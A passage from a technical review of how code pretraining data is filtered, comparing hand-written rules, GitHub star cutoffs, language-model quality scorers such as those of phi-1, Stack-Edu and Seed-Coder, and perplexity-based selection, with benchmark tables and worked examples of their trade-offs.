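| Characters that are hexadecimal | 40% | little code logic |
| Lines with "TODO", "FIXME" or a similar placeholder | 1% | the model would learn to write placeholders instead of code |
| Lines with an `assert` statement | 40% | test files, which are simple and repetitive |
| Python function definitions per line | 20% | functions too simple, or bad formatting |
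| Python lines that are imports | 30% | little code logic |

The team scored every file once on every rule and stored the scores. It then chose rough thresholds for all the rules together and refined them one at a time. For each rule, it examined the files that only that rule would discard. If those files were mostly bad, it settled on the best threshold, and if not, it dropped the rule. This is a sensible way to look for false removals, because a file that fails five rules is little help in judging any one of them.

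Even so, some of the published thresholds look harsh. If the placeholder rule applies as written, a single "TODO" comment is enough to discard any file shorter than 100 lines. The function rule discards a Python file with more than one function per five lines. Take a class made of small methods like this one:

`def area(self):`
`    return self.width * self.height`

With a blank line after it, each method takes three lines, so the score is about 33%. Many programmers would call that code tidy. The import rule flags the `__init__.py` files that many Python packages use to list their contents, and the assert rule flags test suites. These files don't help a model much with HumanEval, but they are useful to a model that has to find its way around a project or write tests for it. The team weights its rules and adjusts thresholds by language, which may reduce some of these effects.

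Huang and colleagues did not test the rules one by one, because training a model for each setting would have cost too much. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on up to 600 billion tokens of their data and another on The Stack v2, and the model trained on their data learned faster. But their dataset also used a different method of removing duplicates and included more text from the web, so the comparison gives little evidence about the effect of the rules.

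For a check that needed fewer resources, the team plotted embeddings of the files from a small code model. Their data formed a tighter cluster than The Stack v2. The outliers in The Stack v2 were often junk, such as files containing only comments, files of pure hexadecimal, and one-line programs.

### The five-star experiment

Rules of this kind check a file's contents, while a popularity cutoff selects files by their repository, usually by its number of GitHub stars. The idea is that people star good projects, and that good projects contain good code. At least two datasets had used such a cutoff before Ben Allal and colleagues tested one for SantaCoder in late 2022.

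They started from 268 GB of Python, Java and JavaScript that had already been through duplicate removal and the basic rules. Each experiment added one more filter and trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 118 billion tokens, which took 3.1 days on 96 graphics processors. Besides stricter duplicate removal, the filters were:

- Stars: keep only repositories with at least five. This removed 69% of the volume. More than 40% of the files came from repositories with no stars at all, and raising the cutoff to ten would have removed about another 5% of the data.
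- Comments: discard files in which comments make up less than 1% or more than 80% of the characters. This removed 20% of the volume. About 45% of the JavaScript files had no comments, so the rule deleted around half of the files in that language.
- Characters per token: discard files below 2.5 characters per token in Python, 2.9 in Java and 2.6 in JavaScript. This removed about 5% of the volume.

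The last filter uses the average number of characters per token. Tokenizers have single tokens for strings that occur often, such as `return` or a block of indentation, so ordinary code averages several characters per token. Random keys and encoded data break up into very short pieces. Comments in languages other than English can do the same, and the team warned that the filter might be biased against them.

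The table gives the results in percent. HumanEval and MBPP scores are pass@100, with the tasks translated into Java and JavaScript. The "missing line" rows are exact-match scores on fill-in-the-middle tasks.

| Test | Baseline | Five stars | Comments | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Java | 35 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| HumanEval, JavaScript | 33 | 30 | 35 | 35 |
| HumanEval, Python | 36 | 31 | 38 | 36 |
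| MBPP, Java | 54 | 49 | 52 | 53 |
| MBPP, JavaScript | 64 | 59 | 65 | 65 |
| MBPP, Python | 67 | 63 | 69 | 68 |
| Missing line, Java | 64 | 54 | 62 | 67 |
| Missing line, JavaScript | 61 | 57 | 59 | 65 |
| Missing line, Python | 42 | 37 | 44 | 45 |

The star cutoff lowered all nine scores. The team reports that pass@100 fell by 3 to 6 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but all nine together are hard to dismiss as chance, even though the tests are related.

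The other two filters made little difference to function writing. The comment filter helped slightly in Python and hurt slightly in Java on MBPP. It had almost no effect in JavaScript, even though it deleted half of the files, which suggests that a model at this scale could lose many uncommented files without harm. The token filter discarded very little and was the only one to improve missing-line scores in all three languages, by 3 or 4 points.

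The team still chose the comment filter and stricter duplicate removal for the final model, since these had done best on function writing. The final model trained for twice as long and wrote functions much better, but its missing-line scores (62, 60 and 44) were about the same as the baseline's.

### Was it only the smaller dataset?

Ben Allal and colleagues argued that the star cutoff hurt performance only partly because it removed more than two thirds of the data. The filtered model's HumanEval scores fell behind early in training, so they concluded that the remaining data was also of lower quality.

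At about three characters per token, the 83 GB left after the star cutoff is roughly 28 billion tokens, so the model trained on it made more than four passes through the data. The baseline model made about 1.3 passes through its own data. Neither model trained on any file twice until the first model finished its first pass, about a quarter of the way through the run. A gap that opens before then must come from which files the cutoff kept, while a later one could come from that or from repetition.

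The mix of languages supports the team's conclusion. The cutoff removed less of the Python than of the other two languages, raising Python's share of the data from 28% to 32%. The star-filtered model therefore trained on more Python than the baseline but did worse on every Python test in the table.

The star cutoff may, however, have removed the code most like the tests without lowering the overall quality of the code. The missing-line test used solutions to HumanEval tasks, so all nine scores measure work on short, self-contained functions. Such functions are common in homework, exercises and personal projects, which rarely get stars. Popular repositories are more likely to be libraries and applications, whose files depend on one another.

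Ben Allal and colleagues also asked their models to write descriptions of Python functions taken from real projects, and scored the overlap with the original descriptions. The star-filtered model scored 18.04, against 17.67 for the baseline, and beat every other filtering experiment. They credit the larger share of Python in the star-filtered data. Popular projects also tend to have better documentation, which would also raise the score.

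The experiment did not include a model trained on a random 83 GB of the baseline data, which would have separated the effect of dataset size from the effect of content. If that model had matched the baseline, the whole loss would be due to the choice of files. If it had done as badly as the star-filtered model, selecting files by stars would be no worse than selecting them at random.

Huang and colleagues repeated the test two years later with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and the same five-star cutoff, over about 100 billion tokens. The star-filtered model again did worse on HumanEval, although its training loss was lower. The team concluded that starred code is higher in quality but less diverse. They also found plenty of well-structured, algorithm-rich code in the files the cutoff removed, which supports the idea that filtering by stars discards the kind of code that helps models on these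 tests.

The lower loss is weaker evidence than it looks because each model's loss was measured on its own training data, and starred code may be more uniform and easier to predict. If the model made more than one pass over a smaller dataset, the repetition would also lower the loss.

The plots have a similar problem. Huang and colleagues took a tighter cluster as a sign of cleaner data in the comparison with The Stack v2, but took a more concentrated distribution as a sign of lost diversity in the star experiment. Both interpretations may be correct, but a developer cannot tell from the plot alone whether the data became cleaner or less diverse.

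### Where stars are still in use

*Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens for general language models, seems to conflict with this. It found that adding StarCoder's rules and a cutoff on stars to the code-filtering rules of RedPajama, an earlier open dataset, gave better results than RedPajama's rules alone.

This doesn't contradict the SantaCoder finding, because the Dolma team tested the added rules together. The gain could have come from any of them, and the star cutoff could even have reduced it. The Dolma models had about 1 billion parameters, and the team cautions that nobody can fully measure the effect of code in the training data until a model can write programs that run. SantaCoder's models were about the same size, but Ben Allal and colleagues tested one filter at a time and ran the programs the models wrote.

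Some recent developers still filter by stars. The *daVinci-LLM* (2026) team, which built a general language model, kept only repositories with at least ten stars from its own GitHub crawl. It then applied OpenCoder's filters, although the OpenCoder team had advised against star cutoffs. The daVinci team describes those filters as a light model-based assessment, but the OpenCoder paper lists the lack of model-based filtering as a limitation. The daVinci team also added about 220 billion tokens of GitHub code from NVIDIA's Nemotron collection, which may make up for some of what the cutoff removed.

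The Seed team sharply criticises hand-written rules, but it used a much stricter cutoff for the commit data in *Seed-Coder*. It collected 74 million commits (recorded changes to a project, each with a short message) from 140,000 repositories that each had at least 100 stars, 10 forks, 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. The model learned to predict a change from its message and the surrounding code, so the quality of the data depends on the messages and the habits of the people who wrote them. Stars are a more plausible guide to those than to the quality of a single file. The SantaCoder and OpenCoder experiments tested neither commits nor editing tasks, so they don't show whether the cutoff was a mistake.

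Star counts are least risky when used to choose between copies of a file. When files are identical or nearly so, Huang and colleagues keep the one from the repository with the most stars, and The Stack v3 does much the same. If the files really are copies, a poor choice loses one version, but a similar one stays in the dataset.

Popularity can also determine which languages a model learns. StarCoder's training set included every language with more than 500 MB of data, those in the top 50 of two popularity rankings, and dialects of languages already on the list. It excluded configuration languages such as Nix and Puppet, as well as ActionScript, which is no longer actively supported.

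BigCode applied a gentler version of the idea to issues, the threads in which users report problems. It kept threads with at least two participants, and threads with one participant if the text was under 7,000 characters. It also randomly removed some commits from certain groups. For example, commits that changed at most two lines had a 50% chance of being kept. Random removal reduces a doubtful group's share of the training data but, unlike a hard cutoff, leaves some of it for the model to learn from.

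### Strengths and limits of rules

The Assembly case shows the main advantage of rules. BigCode could see which files the letter rule had flagged, understand why, and change the rule for only the affected languages. The Seed team also acknowledges that expert rules are easy to control and interpret.

Rules are also easy to revise. Huang and colleagues store each file's scores separately from the thresholds, so they can change a threshold without reading the files again. They recommend running the rules late, after duplicate removal, because developers adjust them often and would otherwise have to repeat every later step. The drawback, as described for The Stack v3, is that duplicate removal may keep the copy that a rule later deletes.

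A developer can sometimes repair a file instead of discarding it. More than 15% of the code files in OpenCoder's data began with a copyright notice. One more rule can delete the notices without reducing coverage, whereas discarding those files would have removed a large share of professionally written code.

*Seed-Coder*, from ByteDance, argues that rules cover only what people can define precisely, can conflict with each other, and have to be extended and maintained for every language. OpenCoder supports the point about maintenance, since it covers 607 languages but has language-specific rules for only eight.

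The team also complains that rules reflect personal taste. Some programmers think detailed comments help a model connect code with its meaning, while others think they crowd out the code. A short file that only calls a few library functions looks worthless to one expert and like a basic building block to another. The published filters show the same disagreement. SantaCoder's comment filter discarded files with almost no comments, but its effect on the scores was too small to show whether that preference was right. OpenCoder's function rule penalizes files made of very short functions, although common advice on readable code is to keep functions short.

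The Seed team adds that rules are hard to make stricter or looser, which is only partly fair, since every threshold is adjustable. The more serious limitation is that each rule tests only one property, so a file that narrowly fails a single rule is discarded however good it is otherwise. Suppose each of 130 rules wrongly discards one good file in 1,000, independently of the others. Only 0.999^130, or about 88%, of the good files would pass all of them. The rules would remove about 12% of the good files even though each one would look almost harmless on inspection.

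## Quality scores from classifiers and language models

Unlike a hand-written rule, a learned quality score takes the whole file into account, so a program with one very long line can still pass. But a learned score is much harder to inspect than a rule, because a neural network produces a low score without a readable reason.

Developers build most learned filters for code in the same way. A large language model rates a sample of files, following a prompt that describes what the developers are looking for. The developers then train a much smaller model to predict these ratings, score the whole corpus with it, and discard every file below a threshold. They use the small model because the large one would usually cost too much to run on billions of files.

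The resulting score estimates quality, while perplexity only measures how predictable a text is. The score can be wrong because the small model mispredicts the rating that the large model would have given, or because the large model's ratings have little to do with what helps a model learn. Comparing the two models' ratings on some extra files reveals mispredictions and takes little compute, but testing whether the large model's ratings are useful requires a training run.

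### phi-1's classifier of "educational value"

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, used the recipe to train phi-1, Microsoft's 1.3-billion-parameter Python model. They had read random files from The Stack and found many to be poor teaching material. Some depended on other files, some only set constants or configured windows and buttons, and others had algorithms hidden in long, badly documented functions. They wanted data that resembled a good textbook.

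The filtering started with more than 35 million Python files and Stack Overflow posts, about 35 billion tokens in all. GPT-4 rated about 100,000 of them for their educational value to a student learning basic programming. An existing code model turned each file into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, then learned to predict the rating from the embedding. The filter kept about 6 billion tokens, roughly a sixth of the data.

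The paper prints a file from each end of the scale. The highly rated one consists of short functions that normalise vectors and compute the distance between them. The low-rated one is part of a plugin for the text editor Vim, and sets more than a dozen fields to their starting values. A student would learn little from it, but a model that has to repair editor plugins might learn more, because it would see how a plugin class is usually set up.

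To test the filter alone, the team trained models with 350 million parameters. On the unfiltered data, the HumanEval score levelled off at 12.19% (20 of the 164 tasks), even after about 200 billion tokens of training. On the filtered data, it reached 17.68% (29 tasks) after about 76 billion tokens. More training on the unfiltered data would probably not have closed the gap. But the gain is nine tasks, on a test of short, self-contained exercises like those GPT-4 had in effect been asked to look for.

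### Arctic-SnowCoder's four scorers

Wei, Han and Samdani (2024), in *Arctic-SnowCoder*, tested whether educational value is the right criterion for scoring code. They built four scorers, each a linear model on top of the same text-embedding model. They trained one on 400,000 ratings of educational value from the language model Mixtral, and the other three to separate examples of good code from random files in the corpus. Those three differed only in their examples of good code.

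For each scorer, the team took the highest-ranked files in every language until it had about 10 billion of the corpus's 400 billion tokens. It then continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter model, already trained on 500 billion tokens, on that selection. The scores are pass@1 in percent. EvoEval is a set of 500 tasks made by altering problems from existing benchmarks.

| Data for the extra training | HumanEval | MBPP | EvoEval |
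|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 17.1 | 33.9 | 7.4 |
| Random files | 15.9 | 30.7 | 8.0 |
| Scored for educational value | 19.5 | 27.8 | 10.4 |
| Scored for likeness to educational files and instruction data | 21.3 | 37.3 | 10.4 |
| Scored for likeness to synthetic code files | 19.5 | 33.9 | 9.2 |
| Scored for likeness to synthetic code files and instruction data | 22.0 | 40.2 | 11.6 |

Selecting files for educational value raised scores on HumanEval and EvoEval but gave the lowest MBPP score of all, with 11 fewer of the 378 tasks solved than with random files. The scorer that used instruction data, which pairs requests with model-written programs, gave the best results. Benchmark tasks have a similar form.

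The team also measured how reliably each scorer ranked a benchmark's solutions above random files from the corpus. With few exceptions, the better a scorer did at this, the better the trained model did on that benchmark. Wei and colleagues conclude that high-quality data is essentially data that resembles the tasks a model will face.

That definition makes such experiments partly circular. A scorer that recognises benchmark solutions selects files that look like them, and a model trained on those files does well on the benchmark. This is fine if the benchmark represents the work people want done. In a longer run, the team trained on 50 billion tokens chosen with its best scorer. The score on HumanEval, under the stricter EvalPlus tests, rose from 14.0% to 21.3%, but the score on BigCodeBench, which requires using software libraries, rose only from 10.3% to 12.3%. The team left BigCodeBench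 out of the four-way comparison to save time, so we don't know which scorer would have done best on it.

### Stack-Edu

*SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) again used ratings of educational value, this time for many more languages. Its dataset, Stack-Edu, starts from about 450 billion tokens of code in the 15 largest languages in StarCoder2's training set. BigCode's rules had already cleaned this code, so any gain from the ratings is in addition to what the rules achieve.

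The 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3 rated files from 0 to 5. The team trained a separate classifier for each programming language on 500,000 rated files and generally kept files that scored 3 or more, which left about 125 billion tokens.

For most languages the classifiers reached an F1 score above 0.7 at that threshold. F1 combines precision and coverage into one number:

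F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

A classifier with 70% precision and 70% coverage has an F1 of 0.7. It discards 30% of the files that Llama 3 would have kept, and Llama 3 would have rejected 30% of the files the classifier keeps. These errors are substantial even if all of Llama 3's ratings are right.

To test the data, the team took a 1.7-billion-parameter model already trained on 3 trillion tokens, mostly web text, and trained it on 200 billion more, about 14 billion per language, once with the original code and once with the filtered code. The scores below come from HumanEval for Python and, for the other languages, from MultiPL-E, a set of such tasks translated from Python.

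| Language | Before filtering (billion tokens) | After filtering | Share kept | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 50.6 | 21.8 | 43% | 20.7 | 25.6 |
| C++ | 69.7 | 16.0 | 23% | 16.7 | 24.8 |
| JavaScript | 45.3 | 11.1 | 25% | 18.2 | 22.4 |
| Java | 45.6 | 42.1 | 92% | 17.6 | 22.7 |

All four scores rose. In Python, C++ and Java, the filtered data exceeded the 14 billion tokens that the model trained on, so the model did not need to repeat files and the gains come from which files the filter kept. The filtered JavaScript was smaller than that, so the model must have repeated about a quarter of it. Each gain is only a handful of tasks, but four gains in the same direction are reasonably convincing.

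For Java, a threshold of 2 worked better than 3 and removed only 8% of the tokens. The score still rose by 5.1 points, about as much as for Python, where the filter removed 57%. This is only one language, but the result suggests that discarding just the worst files may produce much of the benefit with far less risk to coverage.

The team had no benchmark for Markdown, so it chose the Markdown threshold by reading samples. A developer filtering a language without a good benchmark has to do the same.

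### Seed-Coder's scorer

The scorer in *Seed-Coder* removes far less than the others.

| | Source of the standard | Sample | Scorer | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | ratings by GPT-4 | about 100,000 files | random forest on embeddings | about 6 of 35 billion tokens |
| Arctic-SnowCoder | examples of good code | 300,000 examples | linear model on embeddings | 12.5 of 400 billion tokens, for a late training stage |
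| Stack-Edu | ratings by Llama 3 | 500,000 files per language | one classifier per language | 125 of 450 billion tokens |
| Seed-Coder | ratings by DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 222,066 files | one regression model | about 90% of files |

The team sampled 222,066 files and had the language model DeepSeek-V2-Chat rate each one. The prompt asks for a short explanation followed by a number from 1 to 10, based on four criteria:

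- Readability: a reasonable amount of comments, descriptions of functions, consistent formatting and sensible names.
- Modularity: functions that are not too long, each with one clear task.
- Clarity: little repetition, few leftover debugging messages and no large blocks of disabled code.
- Reusability: no syntax or logic errors, little data written into the code, and enough complete functionality to be useful elsewhere.

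Regardless of these criteria, the rater must give a score of 0 to files that are mostly configuration or data, have almost no logic, or carry a comment showing that a program generated them. BigCode's rules on letters, line length and generated-file markers target largely the same files.

The team kept only the number from each response and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1. It then fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter language model to predict that number. Unlike a classifier, which outputs a category, this regression model outputs a quantity. The team chose regression so that it could set the threshold after training and change it without retraining. It removed roughly the lowest-scoring 10% of files.

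Before choosing DeepSeek-V2-Chat to rate files, the Seed team compared its ratings with those of DeepSeek-Coder-33B and GPT-4 Turbo. The three models largely agreed, with small differences in which files they scored 0. This agreement supports the choice of rater, but all three models could make the same mistakes in judging code quality.

### How large the scorer's errors are

The team tested the scorer on 1,178 files and reported its error in two ways. The ordinary mean absolute error averages the distance between the predicted score ŷ and the rater's score y over all N files:

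overall error = (1/N) × Σ |ŷ − y| = 0.91

The other figure first averages the error separately for the files that the rater scored 0, those it scored 1, and so on up to 10. It then averages the 11 results:

error by score = (1/11) × Σ (mean of |ŷ − i| over the files rated i), for i from 0 to 10, = 1.37

The overall error counts every file equally, so the most common scores dominate it. The error by score counts every score equally, whether a few files received it or hundreds did. The gap between the two errors means that the scorer does worse on the rarer scores. For example, if five common scores cover 90% of the files with an average error of 0.8, and six rare scores cover the rest with an average error of 1.85, the overall error is about 0.91 and the error by score is about 1.37.

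The scorer is likely to rate very bad files too high and very good files too low because it was trained to minimise squared error on unevenly spread ratings. When a model trained this way cannot predict a rating accurately, it keeps its error low by predicting a value close to the common ratings.

For a filter that removes the bottom tenth, errors at the low end matter most. The team says that files deserving a 0, which it most wants to remove, remain hard to identify. A prediction for such a file can hardly be too low, so nearly all the errors there let bad files through, which reduces precision but does not remove useful code. False removals occur when the scorer places a file below the threshold that the rater would have placed somewhat above it. Their number depends on how many files lie close to the threshold, so it can't be determined from the published errors.

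The gap in language coverage is more serious. The 222,066 rated files come from 21 languages, with 26,924 in Python and about 7,000 to 10,000 in each of the others. Six of the 21 are formats for documents and web pages, such as Markdown, TeX and CSS. The team then used the scorer on a corpus of 89 languages, so 68 had no rated examples. These include Rust, Swift, Scala, Haskell, Fortran, Assembly and the hardware language Verilog.

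The scorer had presumably seen some of these languages during pretraining, and neat layout looks similar in most of them. But the criteria suit some languages better than others. Dockerfiles, makefiles and Protocol Buffer definitions (which describe the format of messages between programs) consist mostly of settings and declarations, and the scoring rules give zero to files with little logic. An Assembly program with long tables of constants could fail for the same reason it failed BigCode's letter rule. The team reports errors by score but not by language, so a bias against one language would not be visible.

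It also matters whether the threshold applies to the whole dataset or to each language separately. *Seed-Coder* describes removing the lowest-scoring 10% of the whole GitHub dataset. If the scorer rates Fortran a point lower than equally good Python, Fortran loses a larger share of its files. Wei and colleagues ranked files within each language and kept the original mix of languages, which prevents this, but it also means the filter keeps the same share of every language, even when one has better code than another.

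### What the scores reward and what they miss

Most of Seed-Coder's criteria concern how code looks. Correctness is one item under reusability, and a model that reads a file without running it has to infer whether the code is correct. The Seed team gives the temperature function that can never report "Freezing" as an example of code that misleads human reviewers, because its comments and structure look sound. Those features should also earn it a high score under the team's own prompt. DeepSeek-V2-Chat might notice the impossible condition, but it is much less certain that a 1.3-billion-parameter model would. The paper gives no score for the function.

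The LED display script is a harder case. The team uses its hidden picture to argue that people cannot judge every file, but the picture is even harder for a language model to detect, because the model reads the script as a long sequence of tokens. The prompt also tells the rater to give 0 to files with too many lines of numbers or strings, so the script would probably score 0, even though it is working code that somebody wrote by hand.

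The Seed team objects that hand-written rules reflect personal taste, for example about comments, but its own prompt asks for comments. The team applied this preference more strictly when it selected about 130 billion tokens of especially good data for the late stage of pretraining. It trained fastText, a very fast text classifier, on about 100,000 good examples from each source and on two sets of bad ones. One set was random, and the other contained deliberately difficult cases, including files that had high quality scores but no comments. The classifier therefore learned to reject good code for lacking comments.

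The team defends its approach by citing Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which he argues that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform methods built on human expertise. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) draws a different conclusion from the same essay, arguing from experiments on web text that filters themselves may be the human-designed step that stops helping when computing power is plentiful.

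The Seed team found and corrected one bias in the scoring of its web data. A language model scored web pages about code from 0 to 10. It consistently gave high scores to online shops, documentation and pages about colours because their layout was regular, and low scores to forums and discussion sites because their posts were untidy, even though they contained valuable material. A forum thread in which several people find the cause of an error may be much more useful than a neat product page that scores higher.

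The team responded by setting a different threshold and sampling rate for each category of page. If shop pages typically score 8 and forum pages 5, for instance, a single threshold of 6 would remove most of the forum pages, while thresholds of 8 for shops and 4 for forums would keep most of both. The corrected pipeline produced about 1.2 trillion tokens.

The correction requires someone to know the categories and notice that one of them scores too low. The pattern was visible for websites because they fall into obvious types. The Seed team describes no similar correction for its GitHub files, among which the untidy but useful ones might be research scripts, old system code or tests. A developer could look for such cases by sorting files by purpose, as Tu and colleagues did with Python, and comparing each group's average score.

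Filtering by correctness can instead bias the data against difficult problems. For its fine-tuning data, the team asked a model to score answers for correctness alone and discarded those with low scores. Difficult problems had more wrong answers, so the filter removed many of the hardest examples, and the team had to recover some by running and repairing the code.

### What a scorer adds to rules

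*daVinci-LLM* provides the best direct test of a learned filter against hand-written rules. It scored its code with GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model from OpenAI, using Seed-Coder's criteria, and removed the low-quality files. It then trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 500 billion tokens and compared it with one trained on code filtered only by rules.

| Test | Rules only | Model-based filter | Difference |
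|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.43 | 54.70 | +0.27 |
| EvalPlus | 48.58 | 48.39 | −0.19 |
| MBPP | 42.40 | 45.80 | +3.40 |

The average over the three code tests rose by 1.16 points, almost all of it from MBPP. The HumanEval difference is equivalent to less than half a task. Scores on general knowledge and science rose by only 0.07 and 0.14 points.

The daVinci team suggests that basic programming benefits more from cleaner examples than advanced problems do. This is hard to reconcile with the scores on HumanEval, which also consists of short functions, because they hardly changed. Chance may explain some of the difference between the tests. The team calls the gains incremental and concludes that filtering alone may not be enough.

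The paper names the 120-billion-parameter model as the source of the scores and mentions no small model trained to imitate it. If the large model did all the scoring, mispredictions like those of Seed-Coder's scorer did not cause the small gains. A likelier reason is that the filter mainly removed configuration files, data files, code with minimal logic and generated code. Rules already catch much of that material, so the scorer had little left to find.

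*Seed-Coder* plots benchmark scores during pretraining for data that had passed only minimal rules and for data that had also passed the language-model filters. The paper presents the curves as a glimpse of the filters' effectiveness, but gives no table of scores. Its baseline is also probably weaker than daVinci's, because minimal rules leave more bad files for a scorer to remove. The curves support using some quality filter, but they provide little evidence about whether a scorer beats a well-made set of rules.

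The larger gains for phi-1 and Stack-Edu came from much stricter filters that selected specifically for educational code. Both projects were tested mainly on HumanEval or translations of it. The daVinci filter removed bad files without selecting for textbook style, so it helped the model less on textbook-style tests. The difference in results may therefore reflect how closely the data matched the test as much as how good the filters were.

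### Why a classifier filter can help without finding what it looks for

Some filters don't use ratings. Instead, developers train a classifier to distinguish a small reference set of good documents from the raw corpus, then keep the documents it finds most similar to the reference set. Three of Wei and colleagues' scorers work this way, as does the fastText step in Seed-Coder. People usually assume that the filtered data resembles the reference set, which is too small to train a language model on by itself.

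Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this assumption is wrong. Their experiments used web text and mostly models with 350 million parameters, but the mathematical part of the argument applies to any classifier of this type. Let p_ref(x) be the probability of a document x in the reference set and p_raw(x) its probability in the raw corpus. A perfect classifier that trains on equal numbers from each gives the score

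s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_raw(x)).

Dividing through by p_raw(x) shows that this score increases with the ratio r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_raw(x). A document ranks high if it is much more common in the reference set than in the raw corpus, even if it is rare in both.

Suppose the reference set contains programming-course solutions. Plain utility functions make up 4% of it and 2% of the raw corpus, so their ratio is 2 and their score is 0.67. Puzzle solutions in a distinctive style make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the raw corpus, so their ratio is 10 and their score is 0.91. A strict filter keeps the puzzle solutions and discards the utility functions, which are four times as common in the reference set, so the filtered data resembles only an unusual part of that set.

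The experiments show the same effect. The team filtered a web corpus with several different reference sets, kept progressively smaller shares of it, and trained a model on each. As the filter became stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally improved, while the loss on the reference set usually fell and then rose. With two of the reference sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference documents worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

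To find out why, the team divided one reference set into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring part and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part, which looked most like ordinary web text. The classifier was in effect filtering the reference set too. The highest-scoring part was also closest to the benchmark questions. Fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on it improved ARC-Easy accuracy, but fine-tuning on the whole reference set did not.

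The team used a small reference set to select the top 20% of the corpus, which became a larger reference set. A model trained directly on this larger set reached 50.1% accuracy. The team then used the larger set to train a second classifier and kept only the top 1% of documents. A model trained on those documents reached 53.8%. This suggests that a filtered corpus could be better than unlimited reference data.

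Classifiers also learn accidental differences between the reference set and the raw corpus. One question-and-answer reference set had shorter documents than the web corpus, and the classifier learned to treat short length as a sign of quality. Removing the long documents from the reference set did not remove this bias, which disappeared only when the raw documents used in training were also matched for length. Model-written programs used as reference examples for code tend to be short, commented and complete in one file, so a classifier trained on them may be selecting for those features.

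Nait Saada and colleagues propose a stricter definition of "better data". Dataset A is better than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B more accurately than a model trained on B for the same amount of training. This can happen because real training is imperfect and clean data is easier to learn from. The definition worked on documents whose tokens the team had deliberately shuffled. With a few exceptions, training on a less shuffled mixture gave a lower loss even on the more shuffled ones.

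Classifier scores behaved differently. When the team split the web corpus into bands by score, a model trained on a middle band predicted the top 5% of documents more accurately than a model trained on that top 5%. The middle band also beat the bottom 30% by the same measure. The team thinks this may be because the middle band is more diverse. It advises developers to use quality filters to remove bad data at scale, not to extract a tiny "golden" subset.

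The evidence only partly supports that advice. Benchmark accuracy mostly kept improving as the filter became stricter, and the best model in the two-step experiment trained on a top 1%. But the team started from a corpus of 32 trillion tokens, so it never had to repeat any text. The top 1% of a trillion tokens of code is only 10 billion tokens, so a developer with a large token budget would have to repeat those files many times.

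The argument about ratios does not apply to scorers trained on ratings, such as those for Stack-Edu and Seed-Coder, because they do not compare a reference set with the raw corpus. Their highest scores may still be unreliable for selecting the best files. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open general language model, used classifiers from the Stack-Edu work and found that weighted random sampling from the upper 20% of the score range in each language gave better results on code benchmarks than taking the top-scoring files.

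## Selection by perplexity, embeddings and influence

A learned quality score depends on someone's description of good code, but perplexity, embedding and influence methods do not. A perplexity filter measures how well an existing model already predicts a file. An embedding filter uses the file's position relative to other files in the embedding space, and an influence method estimates how much training on the file would help with chosen tasks. None of these methods checks whether code is correct or well written, so all of them can discard good code.

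### Perplexity

Perplexity is the loss on a single text, put through the exponential function. For a file of N tokens,

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))),

where P is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A model that predicts every token with certainty scores 1. A model that gives the right token a one-in-four chance every time scores 4, as if it were guessing among four options.

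Some filters discard files with either very low or very high perplexity. A model learns little from files it already predicts well, such as copied licence texts and tables that repeat the same values, because training changes the network most where its predictions are wrong. Files with high perplexity are often noise, such as encoded data. Broken code also tends to have higher perplexity. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 study by Ray and colleagues that found buggy code less predictable than other code.

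A model is bad at predicting code that was rare in its training data, so a correct Fortran solver or a device driver full of hardware-specific names can score as badly as scrambled text. Perplexity can't distinguish code that a model cannot learn from code that it has not learned yet, and developers most want to keep the second kind.

Experiments on general text suggest that removing low-perplexity documents is safer than removing high-perplexity ones. *When Less is More* (2023) ranked documents by perplexity, using reference models of 124 million to 52 billion parameters, and trained new models on different parts of the ranking. Training on only the middle or highest part could give better results than training on everything, while training on only the lowest part gave the worst results. Larger reference models produced more useful rankings.

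In *CodeShell Technical Report*, Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2024) removed only high-perplexity code. Combined with rules and a learned quality score, this cut reduced their data to 100 billion tokens, on which they trained a 7-billion-parameter model for five epochs. The model beat CodeLlama-7B in JavaScript, Java and C++ but did worse in three smaller languages: D (8.9% against 11.6%), Julia (22.1% against 25.3%) and Lua (22.4% against 30.5%). The team suspects that good data is harder to find for small languages.

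Removing the files with the highest perplexity could make that shortage worse, but the published counts don't show that it did. The full pipeline kept about 3% of the Shell files and under 2% of the C# files, although Shell is much harder for models to predict. It kept almost exactly 0.45% of the files in many other languages, including HTML and Erlang, which looks like a fixed sampling rate.

### SynthCoder's model-specific filter

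Yu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SynthCoder*, used perplexity to choose fine-tuning data for models that fill in missing code. They took files in six languages from The Stack v2, kept only repositories with at least 256 stars, and applied OpenCoder's rules. They then measured perplexity with the model they were about to fine-tune and discarded the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity and the 5% with the highest.

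The team fine-tuned two models, Seed-Coder-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and selected a separate set of a million examples for each from the same pool. One model may have memorised a file that is new to the other, so a single ranking would be wrong for at least one of them. Scoring examples separately for each model is practical in fine-tuning because the dataset is small. In pretraining, the model that should do the scoring doesn't exist yet, so developers have to use another model.

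This filter removes a fixed percentage, so it would have discarded 10% of the examples even if all of them had been good. The six languages (Java, Python, Go, JavaScript, C++ and TypeScript) are all popular, so the high-perplexity end contained few rare languages, though it could still have contained unusual code in common ones. Yu and colleagues trained several variants to test other parts of their method, but all of them used perplexity-filtered data, so the effect of the filter is unknown.

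### Languages that models find hard to predict

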